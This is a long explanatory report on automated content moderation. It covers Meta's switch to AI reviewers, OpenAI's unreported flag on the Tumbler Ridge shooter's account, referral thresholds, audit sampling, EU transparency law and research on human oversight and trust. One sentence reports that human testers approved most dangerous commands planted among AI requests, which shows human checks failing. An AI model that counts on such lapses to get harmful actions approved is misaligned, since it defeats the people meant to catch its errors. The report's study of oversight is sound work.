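Meta hasn't published the number of cases in these tests, the kinds of content and languages they covered, or the threshold. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that before deployment the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and that every model must meet accuracy benchmarks, but it doesn't give the benchmarks. If those experts supplied the correct answers for the 13% result, the "humans" the AI outperformed were presumably ordinary reviewers. It would matter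 a great deal whether they were contractors hurrying through a queue or staff with time to think.

It is also unclear which AI Meta tested. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the tests took place since March, and that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% to the *Financial Times* in June, *The New York Times* in July and *The Guardian* in November, when it called them the results of its latest tests. Either new tests produced the same averages, to the percentage point, or the figures given in November were at least five months old.

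Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, for the first half of 2026, offers a partial check. It puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Facebook's figure has hardly changed since late 2025, but the share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% to about 8%, a bigger improvement than expected from the 13% result. The headline figures combine decisions by people, older software and new AI, so it isn't clear from them which of these improved.

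Meta credits language models with one reduction in harm. After Meta used the models to close gaps in enforcement, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which would be a drop of more than a quarter.

However, Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the AI that removes nudity and the AI that helps measure it miss the same posts, prevalence will seem to fall further than it has. Meta said changes in measurement had already raised Instagram's nudity figure in three successive quarters of 2025. The company could check whether AI is distorting the figure by having people label the same samples and publishing both results.

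### What people were angry about

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out another review. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) cites this case from *The New York Times*, along with that of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. Meta had deleted Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material.

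Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts. If they posted the material, the software may have flagged the posts correctly but attributed them to the wrong person, an error an appeal should fix. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the newspaper raised. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new AI, and might even be a reason to roll it out sooner. But the reply does little for the owners, who lost their accounts to Meta's automation either way. The newspaper still blamed "Meta's AI moderation" in its headline, much as participants in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues thought less of one algorithm after a different one failed.

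Constantin writes that Meta planned to let AI handle these appeals and that an automated process rejected Hanson's. Under Meta's published plan, however, people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A person may have reviewed Hanson's case, but the reply gave no sign of it. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

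Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarises interviews in which unnamed staff told *The Guardian* that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. They said the AI often removed harmless posts and missed nuance, especially outside English. Meta says the new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages. But a system can still judge posts badly in a language it covers, and results could worsen in some languages despite an average improvement of 13%. One employee said that even people with contacts inside Meta struggled to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

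The staff also couldn't rule out political motives in how Meta designed its systems, and one said AI gave the company "plausible deniability". Meta called claims of political bias baseless. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. These are only the cases the group documented, and nobody has established how many involved AI. Meta said most of the Brazilian takedowns were to comply with court orders or election rules.

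Some critics worried more about harmful content that Meta failed to remove. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. A former Meta trainer argued that human reviewers remain essential for protecting children (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). But much of the criticism about harmful content was aimed at Meta's decisions rather than its software. SMEX objected to the retreat from proactive enforcement, and Hutchinson, in a headline about harassment, blamed "lax community standards".

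The lost jobs mattered most to people inside the company, but they also affected users, because the layoffs removed some of the people who could have corrected mistakes. Few critics defended the old arrangement. Former moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour to look at graphic material, had sued Meta over harm to their mental health. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who observes that people disapprove when moderation traumatises humans, but complain about jobs and accountability when AI does it.

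Judging by news stories and a petition, users' anger at automation itself was mostly about false alarms and the lack of anyone to appeal to. False alarms come to light more easily than misses, but this evidence still runs against the idea that misses do the most damage to trust. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. The title of York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) suggests that by July 2026 the group's staff had given up on automated moderation being temporary.

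Better accuracy alone is unlikely to satisfy these users. Even if AI cut Meta's total wrongful removals by 13% from their late-2025 level, about 500,000 a day would remain, and the people affected would still need someone with the authority to reverse the decisions.

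## OpenAI and the warning not passed to police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Meta users who complained loudest said its systems had wrongly closed their accounts. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, faces the complaint that it did too little about a dangerous user its software had caught. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and died by suicide. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT account and banned it without telling the police.

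### From the flag to the ban

Sixteen days after the shooting, an OpenAI vice president described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

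OpenAI required stronger evidence to refer an account to the police than to ban it. Newsday reported that the company's stated threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities but decided that the account did not meet that threshold. Whether the account counts as a catch or a miss therefore depends on whether the queue was meant to enforce OpenAI's rules or to warn the police.

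After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who return had not prevented this.

### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed further suits in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The two sides agree about the flag and the ban but dispute what happened in between.

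| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Software detected the account in June 2025 | Software flagged it for gun violence and planning |
| **Staff review** | OpenAI found a rule violation but no credible and imminent planning | The safety team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police |
| **Referral decision** | The case did not meet the threshold | Executives rejected the recommendation to protect the company's image |
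| **Outcome** | OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police | The same |

The claim that staff disagreed first appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm representing the families, says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some of them wanted to contact the police. British Columbia's lawsuit relies on the newspaper's reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how much independent evidence there is.

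The most specific allegation, and the least certain, is that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone working under Lehane, made the decision and that Altman approved it. One complaint alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. He also denied that politics or public relations played a part. In a December court filing, OpenAI said Altman was not involved either and that the decision had nothing to do with its valuation or image, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. These denials concern who made the decision and why, but leave open whether the safety team recommended calling the police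 and was overruled.

### Where the error was

The detection software flagged the first account. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers also did their job, and the failure lay with the threshold for warning police and the people who applied it.

The threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. Someone could have judged the account a credible threat in June 2025 and still been correct that no attack was imminent, since the attack came eight months later. In that case the rule was at fault, because it excluded a danger that was real but months away. But if executives overruled a safety team that thought the case met the rule, the fault was theirs.

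OpenAI's own position suggests that its referral criteria were at fault. O'Leary wrote that the company has since revised them and "would refer" the same account today. But this explanation also suits OpenAI, because the company can rewrite faulty criteria, and blaming them embarrasses nobody in particular.

Outcome bias is hard to avoid after a mass shooting. A fairer test of the decision not to warn police would be to find all the accounts that looked about as alarming in June 2025 and count how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. OpenAI hasn't published such a count, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers dismissed an exceptional case or one of thousands like it.

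Public criticism mostly targeted the company and its leaders. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said OpenAI had had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP" (the Royal Canadian Mounted Police) could have prevented it. In one complaint, the families' lawyers drew a finer distinction, alleging that "trained threat-assessment professionals" urged a call to the police and that executives refused.

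The software's flag became the best evidence against OpenAI, because it shows that the company had been warned. An AI's warning counted against radiologists in much the same way in the mock-jury experiments. None of these critics blamed the software for its flag. The families would have found it much harder to argue that the company should have called the police if the software had never detected the account.

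Some of the criticism does concern software, but it is aimed at ChatGPT rather than the queue that monitors it. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter through ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Either system can fail while the other works, so evidence about one doesn't settle the case against the other.

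The monitoring software caught the user's earlier account but may have missed the second. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist Mark Follman asked the company whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer. If they had, people may have failed to act a second time.

### What OpenAI changed

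Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24 and called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. They had asked for a direct line between the company and Canadian police, which OpenAI promised two days later in O'Leary's letter. The letter and a post on October 30 contain most of the changes that affect referrals.

| Change | Status when announced |
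|---|---|
| OpenAI can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack | In force by February 2026 |
| Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases | In force by February 2026 |
| Direct points of contact with Canadian police | Promised in February |
| Work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria, and more openness about referrals | Promised in February |
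| Better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the software's thresholds | Promised in February |
| A public safety report every six months | Promised in October, with the first due in early 2027 |

The first change matters most, because people planning an attack may never tell a chatbot where or when. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeats the looser criteria but keeps the words "imminent and credible". OpenAI hasn't explained how it now interprets "imminent", but it may read the word more broadly, since it says it would refer an account to the police even though the owner attacked eight months later.

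O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which means before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and by its own assessment it would have referred this one. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had rechecked those accounts.

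OpenAI also changed its responses short of a police referral. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These measures harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, so OpenAI can justify using them on weaker evidence.

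The company has published one figure for its referrals to law enforcement since the shooting, more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to charges. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives an exact count, 126,597, of the reports it sent to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year.

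OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet. That puts his arrest in June, so this referral can't have been one of the 200. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

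### The apology and the province's lawsuit

In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. But British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had taken no meaningful steps to address the community's concerns. OpenAI also refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

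British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. The province wants them to pay recovery costs, including the cost of replacing the school, and wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province wins that order, a judge will have a say in setting the threshold.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Its December filing added that more than 10,000 messages didn't mention the school or any plaintiff. That may be a good legal argument, but OpenAI's own rules now go further than the duty it describes, since they allow a referral even when the user hasn't named a target. A company can adopt a stricter policy than the law requires,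 so the new rules don't prove that OpenAI had a duty to call the police in 2025. The court has scheduled a hearing for February 11, 2027.

### What a lower threshold would cost

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them (one in 10 million) are planning an attack this year. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 20 of the 50 to the police, along with one in every million harmless users. Under a lower threshold, it refers 40 of the 50 and one in every 100,000 harmless users.

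| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred | 20 | 40 |
| Real threats not referred | 30 | 10 |
| Innocent people referred | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Innocent people per real threat referred** | **25** | **125** |

Even the lower threshold clears 99.999% of harmless users, a far better rate than radiologists achieved with healthy women in the Swedish mammography trial. But more than 99% of the people referred are still harmless, because so few users are planning an attack.

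Lowering the threshold means referring 20 more real threats and 4,500 more innocent people, or 225 innocent people for each extra threat, which is more than the last row suggests. By the threshold formula, the change is worthwhile if failing to refer a real threat is more than 225 times as bad as referring an innocent person. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured about two dozen. Many people would accept 225 needless police visits to prevent that, so on these numbers the case for the lower threshold is strong.

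The case for the lower threshold gets weaker if referrals often fail to prevent attacks. Police may be unable to do much about someone who has committed no crime and whose attack is months away. If they can stop only one in ten of the extra threats, the number of extra innocent people referred for each extra attack prevented rises to 2,250. Police might also investigate each report less thoroughly when nearly ten times as many arrive. Suppose they stop half of the 20 threats referred under the strict threshold but only a quarter of the 40 referred under the lower one. They prevent 10 attacks either way, so investigating the extra 4,500 innocent people prevents no additional attacks.

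A lower threshold also gives OpenAI's own staff more to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Without more reviewers, extra flags could delay the review of urgent cases.

However, OpenAI may not have needed such a broad change to refer the Tumbler Ridge account, which software had already flagged and staff had already banned. If the families are right that specialists recommended a referral, a rule that the company must follow such recommendations would have been enough. That rule would add only the cases in which executives now overrule the specialists. If there were 50 of those a year and one was a real threat, 49 innocent people would be referred to police. OpenAI could probably calculate the real figure from its records, which would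 be more useful than the number of referrals.

### Who should draw the line

OpenAI has itself stressed the privacy argument. According to CGTN (2026), spokesperson Kayla Wood said the company wanted to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals. OpenAI also told a Canadian newspaper that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. That is a real harm, but OpenAI also has commercial reasons to emphasise it because users confide in its product.

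Civil liberties groups have long objected more broadly to companies scanning private messages for the police, arguing that people who expect to be reported will say less. Someone with violent thoughts might then stop confiding in a chatbot that could have urged them to get help. Raising the threshold would only partly meet this objection, because the software would still scan everyone's messages.

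OpenAI's privacy arguments in court have not helped its credibility. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, among other reasons, when it tried to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3 a judge ordered the release of most of the logs, noting that neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy.

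Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the shooting, but gave no opinion on when it should have done so. The RCMP also hasn't said what officers would have done with a report in June 2025, and the province's claim about one phone call depends on that.

The families' side wants the trials to hold OpenAI's leaders accountable, and one of its representatives told NPR that those leaders shouldn't be trusted with such powerful technology (Michigan Public, 2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, blames a lack of outside control. He argues that only the companies that profit from chatbots examine their safety systems, and that an independent authority should oversee them.

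## Rules and practices for governing automated review

An independent authority like the one Marple proposes would need an estimate of how many harmful cases a company's software had cleared, not just a count of those that became public. To make that estimate, somebody has to review some of the cleared cases again.

### Auditing the cleared cases

In the simplest audit, people judge a random sample of cleared cases without seeing the software's scores. Researchers auditing Bluesky used a similar random sample to estimate its recall.

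People have to read many cases to estimate how many harmful posts the software misses. In the ten-million-post example, the software clears 9.9 million posts, of which 10,000 are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 cleared posts should contain about ten misses, each representing about 990 among all cleared posts. Reading the sample would take 167 hours at a minute a post. With ten misses found, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 4,700 to 18,200, so with 90,000 catches the software's recall could be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

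The auditors' own mistakes can also outnumber the real misses they find. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless posts harmful, they will report about 100 false misses along with the ten real ones. Having a second person check every reported miss would cut the 100 false ones to about one, provided the two people don't make the same mistakes.

Detecting rare, severe harms requires far larger samples. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 misses are serious threats. The sample then has a 90% chance of containing none. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. Finding no threats in 10,000 posts would therefore be compatible with almost 3,000 missed threats in the queue. To lower that limit to 100, the auditors would have to read 297,000 cleared posts without finding a threat.

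Auditors can learn more from the same amount of reading by concentrating on the riskier posts and giving each of those less weight in the total. Suppose the 100,000 cleared posts with the highest scores contain 8,000 of the misses.

| Cleared posts | Misses among them | Posts audited | Misses the audit should find | Posts that each audited post represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with the highest scores | 8,000 | 2,000 | 160 | 50 |
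| The other 9.8 million | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 | 1,225 |

The standard deviation of the estimated total falls from about 3,100 misses to about 1,700. A purely random audit would have to cover 35,000 posts to be as precise. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring posts, where 8,000 readings should turn up only one or two misses. These posts are still worth reading because they include the harmful ones that the software was most confident were fine. An operator can also use signs of risk other than the score, by reading more of the posts that users reported, that spread widely or that mention a named person.

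Auditors can't catch a harm they don't recognise, whatever sample they review. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, gives the example of a juice box emoji that some users post as a code for Jews. An auditor who doesn't know the code would clear the post, as the software did, and record the software's decision as correct.

An audit is more useful if the operator has said beforehand what result would be unacceptable, since almost any figure can be defended afterwards. That limit has to allow for sampling error. An operator that had promised fewer than 15,000 misses couldn't tell from a sample with ten misses in 10,000 posts whether it had kept its promise. A sample with thirty misses in 30,000 posts would give the same estimate, but the top of the range would be about 14,100, which is below the limit.

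Each language also needs its own sample. If 1% of cleared posts are in one language, a random sample of 30,000 includes only about 300 posts in that language. Even if the miss rate there were three times the average, the auditors would have a 40% chance of finding no misses among them.

There is little direct evidence that agreeing on limits in advance makes queues safer. The best argument for doing so comes from medicine. The Swedish mammography researchers set their margin before they counted the interval cancers, so nobody could accuse them of choosing it to suit the result.

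### The first standard reports in the EU

An operator that publishes its misses may seem worse than a competitor that doesn't look for them. A law requiring every operator to look for and publish its misses would remove that disadvantage, as long as they all measured the same thing.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, they have had to report at least once a year since February 2024. Platforms with more than 45 million EU users must also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

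Early DSA transparency reports were of little use for judging error. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy gives the example of Meta's removals of nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in late 2024. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, so wrongful removals had probably risen. But appeals alone couldn't show what share of removals were correct. Davy, a former data scientist on such systems, points out that platforms can measure this by sampling their own content and judging it.

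A standard template now includes precision and recall, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight large platforms. TikTok and Facebook can't have measured the same kind of thing, so their figures aren't comparable, though they seem to suggest that TikTok's software catches 94% of violations and Facebook's 52%.

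If a platform's three figures all describe one set of posts, they also reveal what share of that set was harmful, because

1 − accuracy = base rate × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

The last column of the table solves this for the base rate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
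| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly three-quarters |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

Facebook's figures could describe everything people posted, since most posts on any platform are harmless. TikTok's figures can't, because they fit a set of posts that was almost entirely harmful, such as posts that users had reported or software had already flagged. High recall on such a set is little evidence of how well the software finds harmful posts that nobody noticed. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same posts, because 94% precision and 95% recall would put accuracy at about 90% or higher. The company may have averaged results from different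 countries. YouTube's recall would mean that its software finds only about one in 670 violations, so it seems likelier that the company used an odd definition.

So Facebook's low recall figure, 52%, may be the most informative one in the table, but a regulator who ranked platforms by recall would penalise Meta for it. The European Commission says the template makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take. To make error rates comparable as well, the Commission will have to specify which posts go into the sample.

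The figures by language are even less complete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. The duty also leaves out languages that many Europeans use but that aren't official in the EU, such as Arabic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites leaked Meta documents in which the company's terrorism-detection software wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time", which presumably means 77% of the Arabic posts it deleted.

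The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long seen platforms' own reports as public relations. But according to Davy, the first audits barely addressed how to measure whether moderation works.

### Reasons, complaints and the right to a human decision

Other parts of EU law protect individual users, mostly from false alarms. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to give a statement of reasons whenever it restricts a post or account, and to disclose any use of automation. Platforms must also send these statements, without personal details, to a public database. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million statements in six months.

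Many of the statements are late or implausible. X took a median of 31 days to submit them and TikTok nearly 18, although the law forbids "undue delay". X marked almost all its decisions as made without automation, even though it reached them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. YouTube's report lists 30 million removals on its own initiative, excluding advertisements, but the database holds 170,000. A researcher therefore can't use the database to find out whether people or software make more wrongful removals.

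A platform that clears a harmful post doesn't have to explain why, so the database doesn't record these mistakes. Someone who reported the post can still complain. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the handling of complaints about both removals and refusals to remove, and the platform can't decide them "solely on the basis of automated means", in Prighter's wording.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies well beyond online platforms, but only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can't leave such decisions entirely to software unless the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it. Putting a warning label over a photograph probably isn't significant enough to qualify, but closing an account somebody relies on for income may well be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court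 of Appeal applied the article to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, and override or stop them. This duty isn't in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for software in regulated products such as medical devices, including software that reads mammograms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, the first from August 2026, partly because the technical standards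 weren't ready. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, so the duty won't apply to most moderation software.

### Can a human overseer catch the errors?

Ben Green disputes the assumption behind these laws that people can spot a machine's mistakes if given the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them, since they defer to bad advice and often override good advice. The policies also do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the person overseeing it when it fails.

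Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among their requests, which fits the first half of this argument. The experiments on shared control of cars fit the second half. Green concludes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it, not that they should let algorithms run alone. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and the public would get to review that evidence. A review queue's operator could produce such evidence with little effort by planting known errors among the cases its overseers see and counting how many they catch.

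Green's objection has less force against human review of appeals than against human approval. In the ten-million-post example, someone who rereads cleared posts finds one error in every 990. Suppose that 20% of the people whose harmless posts the software flagged appeal, along with 5% of those whose flagged posts were harmful. Staff then receive 2,000 justified appeals and 4,500 unjustified ones, so 31% of the cases they review are errors, which makes it much easier to stay alert. Appellants also supply information that the software never had, such as what a joke referred to or that a hacker had taken over the account.

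But appeals leave many errors uncorrected. On those figures, 8,000 of the 10,000 people whose posts were wrongly flagged never appeal. Appeals do even less to correct misses, because nobody appeals over a threat that nobody reported. An appeals reviewer who sees the software's decision first, or who has two minutes and no power to restore an account, may add as little as Uber's staff did. An operator should therefore use audits to find errors and appeals to correct individual cases. It shouldn't treat the reversal rate on appeal as a measure of precision or recall.

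### Voluntary standards

The Santa Clara Principles, which human rights groups and academics drew up in 2018 and expanded in 2021, include many of the same provisions but are not legally binding. Under them, companies should automate moderation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy, and should publish accuracy rates by language and type of content. Each appeal should go to someone who knows the language and context and took no part in the original decision. Users should also be able to appeal when a company keeps up a post they flagged, which allows at least some missed violations to be corrected.

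Twelve large companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, endorsed the first version of the Santa Clara Principles. When the groups behind the principles revised them, they found that only Reddit had fully put them into practice. The revised text doesn't specify how much confidence in automation is sufficient, so a company can endorse it without committing to any error rate. In July 2026, EFF urged companies to adopt it anyway and added that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, but Meta is replacing them.

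Meta also set up the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews its moderation decisions. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on October 1, 2026, announced an inquiry into how the whole industry should use language models for moderation. The Board is asking how the models compare with human reviewers and older classifiers, when software should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. It had already called for independent oversight during Meta's transition and for enough data to assess performance.

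The Board can draw on early access to Meta's new system, which few outsiders have. That access is confidential, so the Board may have answers to questions about Meta's "13 percent fewer mistakes" that it can't publish. Its report will be most useful if it specifies what companies should measure and on which posts, since the EU's template did not.

### Repairing trust after an error

Even a well-audited system will make visible errors, and several experiments have tested ways to keep people using an algorithm after it makes them. A method that would work equally well for a bad algorithm raises trust without giving people any better reason for that trust.

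In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Participants predicted students' scores on a mathematics test and chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten percentile points. In a further study, a limit of two points worked about as well as a limit of ten, so people seem to want some control, even if it is small.

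Participants who could adjust the model also forecast more accurately, because more of them used it and it forecast better than they did. If the model had been worse than its users, letting them adjust it would presumably have made their forecasts less accurate by leading more of them to use it. A slight adjustment also has no obvious equivalent in a review queue, where a post either stays up or comes down. The closest may be letting users choose how strictly to filter their own feeds, within limits set by the platform.

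Explaining errors is riskier. For *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also increased their trust and reliance when the detector didn't deserve it. An operator that blames a missed threat on its software's trouble with slang could therefore win back users whether the software catches 90% of threats or 40%.

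Reich and colleagues tested how evidence that an algorithm learns affects people's willingness to choose it. They asked 300 people to choose between a psychologist and an algorithm for a personality assessment, with a possible $1 bonus for picking the more accurate one.

| What people learned about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| It was right 80% of the time | 50.5% |
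| It was right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six and 80% in its first year | 66.3% |

The preference for the improving algorithm is reasonable because, if those percentages are running totals and the caseload was steady, the algorithm must have been right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year. Publishing a success rate alone also nearly doubled the algorithm's share. That is encouraging for operators that publish theirs, but the rate was a good one and the psychologist had no published record.

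The effect shrank when the improvement was slower. In a study of 800 people, Reich and colleagues told some participants that an algorithm for choosing art had raised its success rate from 55% to 65% over two years. On a scale from 0 (prefer the human curator) to 100 (prefer the algorithm), the average rating rose from 41 to 48, so people still slightly preferred the human.

Changing the software's name persuaded people to use it about as well as showing them a record of improvement. When 200 people could either judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to software whose accuracy they knew nothing about, 43.6% chose the software when it was called an "algorithm" and 66.7% when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". An operator could get the same benefit by relabelling a system it hasn't retrained in a year. None of these experiments tested how to regain the trust of someone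 harmed by an error.

### Investigating one miss

Before lowering the threshold in response to a public miss, the operator should save the content, its score, the software version, the threshold and rules in force, and a record of what any human reviewer did. Lowering the threshold is the quickest response and looks decisive, but it fixes only some kinds of failure.

| What the records show | What probably failed | What might repair it |
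|---|---|---|
| No score | The case never entered the queue | Wider coverage |
| A very low score | The software didn't recognise this kind of harm | Retraining on similar cases |
| A score just below the threshold | Perhaps nothing unusual, or the threshold is too high | An audit, then possibly a new threshold |
| A flag that a reviewer dismissed | The reviewer, the rules or the time allowed | Clearer rules or a second reader |
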